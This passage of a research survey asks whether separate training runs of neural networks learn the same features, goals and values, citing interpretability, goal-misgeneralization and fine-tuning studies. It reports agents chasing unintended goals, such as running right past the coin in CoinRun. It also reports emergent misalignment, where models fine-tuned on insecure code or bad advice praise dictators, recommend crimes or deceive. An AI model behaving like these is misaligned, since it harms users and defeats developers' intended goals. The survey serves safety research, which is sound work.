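Stander, Yu and colleagues later disputed parts of this account in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, giving a different explanation of how networks trained on card shuffles work. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) described further structure that partly reconciled the two explanations. They used this description to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, which was at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks they trained on shuffles of five items. The other networks may contain something the description leaves out.

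*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are both versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In the proposed algorithm, each group of units similarly narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the candidate that the sets have in common.

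If this is right, the two algorithms are more alike than they looked, which strengthens the case for weak universality. The strong form still fails because runs can use different circles, so a researcher who knew one network's circuit would still have to work out which circles the next one used. The description also had to become more abstract to cover every network, and a sufficiently abstract description will fit almost any set of successful solutions.

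In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton trained networks on modular addition and two other tasks so that they learned either steadily or through grokking, a sudden switch late in training. The networks learned the same features both ways, but how efficiently they encoded them differed by up to a factor of ten.

Modular addition may also be unusually favourable to convergence. Every sum has one right answer, so all networks that solve the task compute the same function, whatever circuits they use. But when the training data leave a goal underspecified, two runs whose circuits differ as the clock and pizza algorithms do might also act differently.

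### Attention heads in nine runs

In a language model, an attention head selects which earlier words to draw on when processing the current one. Each layer has several heads, and as with units, those with the same number in different runs don't necessarily match. Trott therefore distinguishes several ways heads from different runs can correspond. They can do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar components, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

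He tested two of these, timing and depth, on heads that attend to the previous token. Such heads help predict text and are simple enough that even small models should have them. He used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token across ten stories.

The heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in models of every size, and the curves for different seeds of one size had an average correlation of 0.99. The heads varied more in depth than in timing. In the smallest models, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

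*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) reports the same split for a more demanding skill. The study looked for attention heads that help a model tell the meat in "marinated lamb" from the animal in "friendly lamb" by attending from "lamb" to the word before it. In nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, attention to that word rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

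A head's attention pattern doesn't establish its function. In the main release of the same model, one of the two best candidates mostly attended to the preceding word. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", it attended to "of". Disabling both candidates did reduce the model's performance on word meanings more than disabling two other heads in that layer. But the comparison across seeds covered only attention and performance, so heads that looked alike in different runs might not have been equally important. In the 410-million-parameter model, disabling the best candidates had a far smaller effect, perhaps because other heads could do the same work.

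### Features that depend on the instrument

Single units are awkward to compare because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better parts. An SAE is a small additional network that researchers train on the activity of a finished model. Its encoder converts the model's activity h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activity from that list:

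h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + z₃e₃ + …

Here b is a constant and each e is a direction in the model's activity. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding h accurately from few nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each direction will then represent one recognizable property, such as "this text is in French", and count as a feature of the model.

If SAEs simply uncovered the model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the SAEs' initial weights. They then paired the features so as to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if the encoder and the decoder gave it the same partner, with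 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared only 42 percent of their features. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated that explanation as accurate, but the second SAE had no similar feature. Finding an interpretable feature in one model but not in another therefore doesn't show that the second model lacks it.

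Agreement depends heavily on how researchers build the SAE. Longer training and an older way of enforcing sparsity raised agreement, while larger dictionaries lowered it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar decline. The share of features matched across seeds fell from 91.8 percent with 512 features to 87.0 percent with 4,096 and 54.5 percent with 32,768, though the largest SAEs also used twice as many features at a time.

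Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, explain much of the disagreement. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in seed, and checked how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75 percent. They used a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose, and half as many features. Many features reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were near the average.

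Removing unstable features damaged the model's next-word predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 38.9 percent of unstable features, compared with 11.3 percent of stable ones.

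Although the unstable features varied, together they covered much the same region of the model's activity in every SAE. Two surveyors could similarly describe every point in the same field using different axes, one measuring distance north and east and the other measuring along two diagonal paths. Li and colleagues found something similar for units in separate networks, but here there was only one network, so all the disagreement came from the SAEs.

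Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features hardly matter when they measured their effect on ordinary text. That is reassuring about ordinary text but less so about values, because a feature active only in rare, high-stakes situations might look as unimportant as one for a stray substring.

Anyone who compares two training runs with SAEs therefore needs a baseline, which they can measure by training several SAEs on each network. Suppose SAEs from two different networks share 38 percent of their features, and two SAEs trained on the same network share 42 percent. Most of the disagreement between the two networks' SAEs could then come from SAE training rather than from differences between the networks. Researchers can also compare what the features do. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched feature pairs have the same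 effect on the model's output, as well as how many point in similar directions.

### One dictionary for nine models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared SAE features across nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. At the intermediate layers, at least 99 percent of features had a counterpart in another model with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was 0.91 to 0.93. By that measure, the models had learned almost the same features.

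But when McCann used an SAE trained on one model to reconstruct the activity of another, the result from the third block onwards was less accurate than guessing the average activity every time.

McCann's explanation is that the models store the same information in rotated coordinates. Suppose one model uses two numbers, the first for how French a text is and the second for how formal it is. In another model, the first number might represent formality and the second how un-French the text is. A Frenchness detector built for the first model would respond to formality in the second, but a quarter turn would align the two models' coordinates. McCann estimated the best rotation for each pair of models from one batch of text. After the rotation, the first model's SAE accounted for 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the other models' activity. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable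 from random ones.

The recovered variance is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears, because an SAE can evidently rebuild activity well without any of the right features. In a smaller model, McCann also gave the SAE random noise with the same average and correlations as real activity, and the SAE still recovered 94 to 98 percent of the variance. A better test is whether individual features respond to the same words in both models. Before rotation, at most 8 percent of features had a correlation above 0.5 between two models. After rotation, 15 to 51 percent did, depending on the layer, but in most layers the majority of features still didn't behave alike.

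The first result is also hard to reconcile with random rotation. If the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, their feature directions shouldn't line up until someone undoes it. In 512 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.1 of zero, and even the best match among several thousand would be far below 0.9. One possible cause of the match is that the SAEs started from the same random directions and changed little in training, in which case the match would not be evidence about the models. Comparing the finished directions with the initial ones would show whether this happened.

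McCann also tested steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. He made one for sentiment by subtracting a model's average activity on negative sentences from its average on positive ones. He made another for names and a third for the size of numbers, then added all three to the other models without rotating them. The vectors changed those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but he measured it with KL divergence, which gives the size of a change and not its direction. The vectors might have reversed the sentiment or just disrupted the models.

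According to the paper's abstract, rotation also makes steering vectors transfer between models. But the experiments it describes used unrotated vectors, and McCann's post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists the improvement from rotation as a prediction. If the prediction held, researchers could find a direction for honesty in one run and apply it to another with little extra work. So far the evidence comes from one independent researcher and models of at most 70 million parameters.

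### Looking for the same goal in several runs

Even if two runs shared every feature, they might not share a goal. The two cleaning robots had the same features and differed only in whether they steered by the location of the dock or of the mat.

A comparison of goals would therefore have to start by showing what a representation does. A researcher could edit the activity in robot B that encodes the mat's position so that it encoded the kitchen's position instead. If B then drove skilfully to the kitchen, that activity would be a good candidate for representing its goal. If B crashed into a wall, the edit would only have damaged its steering. The same edit should not change where A goes. The researcher would then have to repeat the procedure on other runs of the same recipe, fitting the instrument several times for each run, and use the results to predict where each robot would go if the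 mat were moved, before moving it.

Researchers have located a goal representation in a single network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent trained to find a piece of cheese. They identified 11 channels, or groups of units, that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the agent went by changing the activity of those channels. No one appears to have published a study that locates a goal representation in several runs of the same training recipe and uses it to predict which goal each run will pursue. The nearest work on language models looks for directions shared by misaligned fine-tuned copies. These copies usually start from one base model and inherit most of its coordinates, so they are much easier to compare than networks trained separately from the beginning.

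## Experiments in which the training data leave the goal open

Researchers can compare the goals of separate training runs without locating a goal inside any of them. They train agents in situations where two goals always call for the same actions, then test them where the goals call for different ones, as when the cleaner moved the robots' green mat. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that this kind of training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is, so researchers have to repeat the training to find out whether it happens in every run or only one in a thousand.

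### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) described agents that trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave a fuller account. Only the coin earned a reward, and the agents trained on 100,000 different levels, so they couldn't succeed by memorizing a route. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

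Agents trained on CoinRun consistently learned to move right rather than find the coin across random seeds, so CoinRun is mainly an example of runs that converge on the same unintended goal. The researchers suspect that the agents learned this goal because it is simpler than finding the coin. The agents weren't completely indifferent to the coin, as they missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

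Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test, and higher percentages helped more. One reader of the 2021 post estimated from its chart that the 2 percent had cut goal failures to about a third, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the percentage rose. An agent that always runs to the end misses some of the randomly placed coins, so training pushes it, if only slightly, to change.

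Langosco and colleagues also found a mismatch between a single agent's policy, which chose its actions, and its value estimate, which predicted future reward and guided the policy's training. The value estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials. The policy and the value estimate had trained on the same levels but learned different substitutes for the coin. Moving the coin could not have revealed this, because an agent would run past it whether its goal was to go right or to go to the wall. Two training runs could differ in the same way even if both produced agents that ignore the coin.

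### More than a thousand agents in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It picked the gem 89 percent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this preference depended on the seed. They first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it. This made the red line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20 percent of the time, so the agent often had no line to choose.

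They therefore built a simpler maze, five squares by five, with pure colours and no dead ends. This cut the time for a training run on a graphics processor from 40 hours to about 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. They measured ability by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other in 1,000 new mazes. Because a trained agent ran into an invisible object by chance about 20 percent of the time on its way to a visible one, they counted 80 percent as a full preference.

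The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line against textured backgrounds. They differed only in their seed, which determined both the initial weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, while several had no preference but were just as capable. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, and most remained capable. Since equally capable agents from the same training recipe pursued different objects, they had learned different goals rather than failed through lack of skill.

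The proposed explanation lies in how the agents receive colour. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either the red or the green channel. Against a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
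| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel sees both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek believe these are the agents that preferred the green line, which has the same shape as the training goal. If they are right, the apparent preference for colour or shape comes largely from an arbitrary choice of channel that made no difference to the reward in training.

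To check this, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. Agents' preferences on this test accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which was less than the researchers had expected. One exception was Agent-8894, named after its seed, which preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned to look for lines first and green second.

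Another result doesn't fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. Because only the red channel shows the line, they expected the agents to make the same choices. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, which the researchers say they can't explain. In a related test, agents trained on red seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook the lines for walls. The split could arise if some agents also avoided the green component of the yellow line, but this is only a guess.

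Finally, the researchers trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each agent in 11 pairings of objects. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Other unusual agents included Agent-2505, which had no colour preference and was capable in every test, and Agent-2875, which did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour. The researchers searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so they were likely to find some agent that was unique in some respect. Still, a strong preference over 1,000 mazes is unlikely to be a measurement error.

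Ramanauskas and Şimşek question how much a setting this simple can show. They say the mazes may not be varied enough for agents to learn any meaningful generalization, and they expect more complex agents to have real preferences for colour or shape. Real images also rarely contain pure colours. The results may therefore reveal little about what larger systems will prefer, but they do show that a detail of the input format can determine which of two goals an agent pursues when the reward doesn't.

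### How many runs it takes to find a rare goal

If each run has a probability p of producing a particular trait, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n runs has it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trait occurs in 1 run out of 512, the chance of seeing it in five runs is about 1 percent. An even chance would require 355 runs, and a 95 percent chance would require 1,533. Repeating the experiment with another 512 agents would still leave a 37 percent chance of finding no agent like Agent-439.

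We can also ask how common a trait could be if nobody has seen it. The usual 95 percent limit is the rate at which n runs in a row would all lack the trait only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without the trait | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance of having seen a 1-in-512 trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 45% | 1.0% |
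| 10 | 26% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 18% |
| 1,533 | 0.2% | 95% |

Training a large model ten times would be expensive, and even if all ten runs turned out well, it would still be possible that a quarter of all runs go wrong. A single good run is consistent with almost any failure rate. The rate for Agent-439 is also uncertain, because one case among 512 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90.

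Small experiments are much better at finding common disagreements between runs than rare ones. If runs split evenly between two goals, five runs will all have the same goal about 6 percent of the time. If 10 percent of runs have the second goal, that rises to 59 percent.

These figures assume that the test always reveals the trait, which is optimistic. The researchers found Agent-439's preference only because they happened to pair a white gem with a yellow line. The rates are also per training run, not per conversation. If a company trains one model and millions of people use it, a trait that occurs in 1 run out of 512 will be in every copy or in none.

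### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier. On ordinary examples, they were between 83.6 and 84.8 percent accurate, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1 percent of answers on average.

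A model can often get ordinary examples right by checking whether the second sentence reuses words from the first. The researchers therefore tested the copies on pairs where this shortcut fails, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. None of the copies had fully mastered word order, though some used it part of the time while others ignored it entirely.

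All the copies failed on some other constructions, such as passive sentences. They tended to classify "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying "The senators helped the managers", and none scored above 4 percent on sentences of this kind. The runs agreed here because they made the same mistake, much as every skin-cancer classifier might learn to rely on surgical ink.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence that the copies fell into groups as well as varying in their attention to word order. They measured the loss barrier between each pair of copies and grouped those with low barriers between them, which produced two clusters.

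Models in the smaller cluster relied on which words the two sentences shared, regardless of order. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure but had not learned the intended rule either. They tended to treat a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it, so "If it rains, the match will end" would imply "It rains".

Unlike Lubana and colleagues' networks, these copies all trained on the same data, so the seed alone was enough to produce different mechanisms. But models near the border between the clusters behaved somewhat like those on the other side, and the clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples.

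Juneja and colleagues also found clusters on a paraphrase task, and followed the models through training. Some models near the border moved to the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly there, so more training would probably not have made the models agree. But a developer might be able to tell partway through a run which rule the finished model will follow, as the high path dependence account predicts.

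### Two rules of grammar

In the maze and BERT experiments, the researchers repeated a training recipe and recorded how the runs differed. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed the training data to see what made runs differ. They trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each dataset.

A model can turn the statement "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into a question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). Both rules give "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" But for "The dog that can swim will bark", the linear rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" All the questions in training were like the first example, where the rules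 agree, and the test used questions like the second. A model scores 100 percent on that test if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0 if it always follows the linear rule.

The models' second task was to copy statements unchanged. The researchers varied these statements so that some had a clause interrupting the main clause (which linguists call center embedding), as in "The dog that can swim will bark". In others, any extra clause came at the end.

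All 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule when the copying task included no center-embedded statements, but the runs strongly favoured that rule when the task included only such statements. The copied statements determined which rule the models used to form questions, even though they never showed how to form one. Every model answered the familiar questions perfectly.

Mixing the two kinds of statement made the runs disagree. For example, when 10 percent of the copied statements had no center embedding, the runs that settled down ended with accuracy near either 100 or 0 percent on the test questions. In other runs, that accuracy kept swinging up and down, although the loss and the accuracy on familiar questions were steady. The rule such a run seems to have learned depends partly on when the developer stops training.

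Greater variety in sentence structure also made runs agree on a general rule, and the overall mixture of statements determined which rule they learned. With fewer than five different structures among the center-embedded statements, models memorized the ones they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable and results varied between seeds. With 50 or more, the runs reliably learned the hierarchical rule. But when 99 percent of the statements had no center embedding, adding variety to the remaining 1 percent led the runs to the linear rule instead.

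*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* also reports that attention patterns on familiar inputs alone were enough to predict which rule each of hundreds of small networks would follow on new inputs. In some cases, however, removing a pattern showed that it had been suppressing the rule it predicted. A developer could therefore use such a pattern as a warning sign without knowing what causes the behaviour, but removing it might make the behaviour worse.

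### Tests on larger models

There is much less evidence from larger models. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports a test of CLIP, a pretrained image model from OpenAI, on judging whether objects are the same or different. The researchers trained each version with five seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. In the two versions that handled unfamiliar images best, most seeds did well on all three test sets, but one seed in one version and two in the other did much worse on all three. This shows that data order can make a difference, but five runs per version give only a rough idea of how often.

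No one appears to have repeated the CoinRun or maze experiments with a large language model by training one many times on data that fit two goals equally well. The experiments still help show when runs agree, since the conditions for agreement were similar across games and language tasks.

### What made runs agree

Training examples that separate two goals help most directly, but the number needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of levels was enough for a large improvement. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese was instead placed at random in a region around the corner, the agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that the corner was still a good place to look for cheese, whereas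 a randomly placed coin in CoinRun could be far from the end of the level.

More varied experience also prevented the problem that Shah and colleagues saw in the agent trained on games of 25 steps, which kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on games of 100 steps encountered situations without monsters during training and behaved almost exactly like one trained on games of 200 steps.

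*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used similar mazes and varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from its substitute. Agents that did badly on the intended goal still pursued the substitute well, so they had kept their skills. But the charts average over seeds, which can hide differences between agents. An average success rate of 50 percent could mean that every agent finds the cheese half the time, or that half the agents always find it and the rest never do.

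Runs that share a strong bias can also agree when no training examples distinguish the possible goals or rules. The CoinRun agents all tended to move right, and no copy of BERT handled passive sentences well. Such a bias can come from the network's design. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained each of six network types 100 times on ambiguous grammar data. Some types followed the same rule in every run, while with other types, some runs strongly favored one rule and some strongly favored the other.

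Runs differed most when neither the data nor the network clearly favoured one option. The red and green channels were about equally useful for finding a yellow line, and the mixed grammar data partly supported both rules. If this holds for larger models, developers should worry more about unintended goals that are roughly as easy to learn as the intended one than about goals that are much harder to learn.

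Qin and colleagues' results suggest opposite predictions for language models trained on huge collections of text. The text is far more varied than 50 sentence structures, which should help runs settle on general rules. But it also mixes material that supports many different rules and values, and mixed data led different runs of the small models to learn different rules. Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger models or to training on many tasks, so we don't know which effect would be stronger.

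## What repeated post-training does to values and character

Post-training takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it on language models with billions of parameters. They can build several assistants on one base model, or give several base models the same post-training, and see which assistants end up alike. These comparisons help show whether an assistant's values come from its pretraining run, its post-training data or chance during post-training.

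### Exchanging instruction data between base models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) made this comparison for 32 cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgement. A model shows the framing effect, for example, if it prefers a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. Most of these biases aren't values, but a few come close, such as favouring one's own group.

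Itzhak and colleagues used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of example instructions and answers. Tulu-2 contains conversations with an assistant, while Flan contains single answers to more than 1,000 language tasks. OLMo is normally trained on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. They trained each base model on each set separately, with three seeds per combination, which gave them 12 models.

The researchers measured each bias by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, they asked the model how much of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent. The bias score was the difference between the average answers, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each model had a list of 32 scores, so the researchers could measure the distance between any two lists.

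They used these distances to test whether the models grouped better by base model or by instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 if the grouping is meaningless. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is still low. Models with the same base model were only about 11 percent closer to each other than models with different ones. For instruction data, the difference was about 4 percent.

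The clearest effect was on the direction of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the standard fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. After the instruction data was swapped, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models had positive ones.

The random seed used in fine-tuning had a smaller but noticeable effect. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on the knowledge test MMLU, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as noise in how a model expresses a bias it acquired in pretraining. But they assumed from the start that seeds affect only the expression, and three seeds per combination are too few to test that assumption.

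The training method may also have increased the base models' influence on the results. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. But versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned also grouped by base model.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text as well as in their random choices, so this experiment can't show whether a second pretraining run of OLMo would have produced the same biases. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that refusal patterns correlated at 0.98 between small models built on one pretraining run and at 0.81 between models from separate pretraining runs that used the same data recipe.

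### Traits that only some seeds acquire

The same fine-tuning can give a trait to some base models but not others. Of the 278 small networks that Yang and Park pretrained with different seeds, only 15 reached 30 percent accuracy on the mixed-region questions after fine-tuning. At that rate, a developer who pretrained five networks would have about a 24 percent chance of getting at least one that did.

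Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks 14 times each, changing only the order of the examples. The good and poor networks stayed that way, and only those near the boundary between the two varied much from one fine-tuning run to the next.

The good networks were hard to identify in advance. Only two of the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss were good, about as many as in a random selection. Neither initialization nor data order alone made a network good. When the researchers combined the initializations of ten runs with each other's data orders, a run's original score didn't predict how well its initialization or its data order would do in a new combination.

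Values might follow the same pattern as this geometric skill. If pretraining leaves a model strongly inclined to flatter people, every post-training run might produce a flatterer. If the model is instead about equally inclined to flattery and candour, the order of the post-training examples could determine which it learns. A developer who repeated post-training on a single base model would learn only which of these cases applied to that model.

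### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's character through emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples in one narrow area leads to bad conduct in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

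The measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues counted 20 percent of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, but 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. This makes differences between training runs hard to measure, because a small change in a few answers can look like a change in character.

In one of Nadaf's experiments, Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was fine-tuned on bad advice with three seeds and gave misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 21.3 to 34.6. That interval reflects uncertainty about the choice of questions, not how far apart the three seeds were. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-14B models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those fine-tuned on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.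 With 400 answers per model and a true rate of 4 percent, random variation in the generated answers could easily move a result by two points. Insecure code did not produce the higher rate of misaligned answers that was expected, and if anything its rate was lower.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which set how the step size rises and falls during training. They looked for a pair of runs in which one learned the bad advice at least as well as the other but behaved much better elsewhere. Such a pair would have suggested that training could reach different solutions, one limited to financial advice and one broader.

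Zhang and colleagues found a pair of runs whose alignment scores differed by 16 points out of 100 on the 24 questions from earlier work, with the lower-loss run behaving better. On 320 questions about harm, the largest gap in that direction was 1.5 points, so the apparent difference in character came mostly from the small test. Across schedules, the better a run had learned the financial advice, the worse it behaved in general (the correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84 on the larger test). The study varied schedules rather than seeds, so its result is only indirect evidence about repeated runs.

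They also asked how much of the misaligned behaviour was already present in the base model. The harmlessness scores of the base model's answers to each question correlated at about 0.3 with the scores after the harmful fine-tuning, so they account for about 9 percent of the later variation between questions. The internal activity of either the base model or the original assistant, recorded as it processed the questions, predicted between 20 and 50 percent of that variation. These results suggest that a model's earlier training partly determines which questions it will misbehave on.

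Training examples can cause broad misalignment without being obviously harmful. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the highest-rated answer to each question and one with the lowest-rated. Training on either dataset led to broad misalignment, though the low-rated answers led to more. Further training may therefore cause some of the misalignment by weakening a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

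### Similar rates, different conduct

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found a regularity across training settings that suggests chance has a limited role. The researchers compared how often a fine-tuned model showed a trait in the area it was trained on with how often it showed the trait elsewhere. After they converted both rates to probits, the results for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes fell close to the same straight line.

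A probit expresses a rate as a position on a bell curve, so 16 percent becomes about −1, 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Suppose the line is:

probit(rate elsewhere) = probit(rate in training area) − 1

A model that gives bad medical advice 84 percent of the time would misbehave on other subjects about 50 percent of the time. If weaker training lowered the rate of bad medical advice to 50 percent, the rate of misbehaviour on other subjects would fall to about 16 percent. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved models along the line relating the two rates. Training only the later layers made this line shallower for unsafe behaviour, so a model could learn the narrow task well and misbehave less on other subjects.

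If new seeds also only move a model along the line, a developer could predict a repeat run's general behaviour from how well it had learned the narrow task. But two models at the same point on the line can still differ in character. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles, so a single score would not distinguish a model that mostly deceived people from one that mostly encouraged them to take dangerous risks.

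### How brittle the effect is

Rao, Gong and colleagues argued in *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work had claimed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage misaligned the model, but just 40 safe examples made it behave well again. The second round of risky advice then seemed to have little effect, as if the safe examples had made the model resistant to it.

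The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and this difference had produced what looked like a lasting change in the model's values. After Rao and colleagues rewrote the safe answers to match the risky ones in length, a second round of training on risky advice misaligned the model again.

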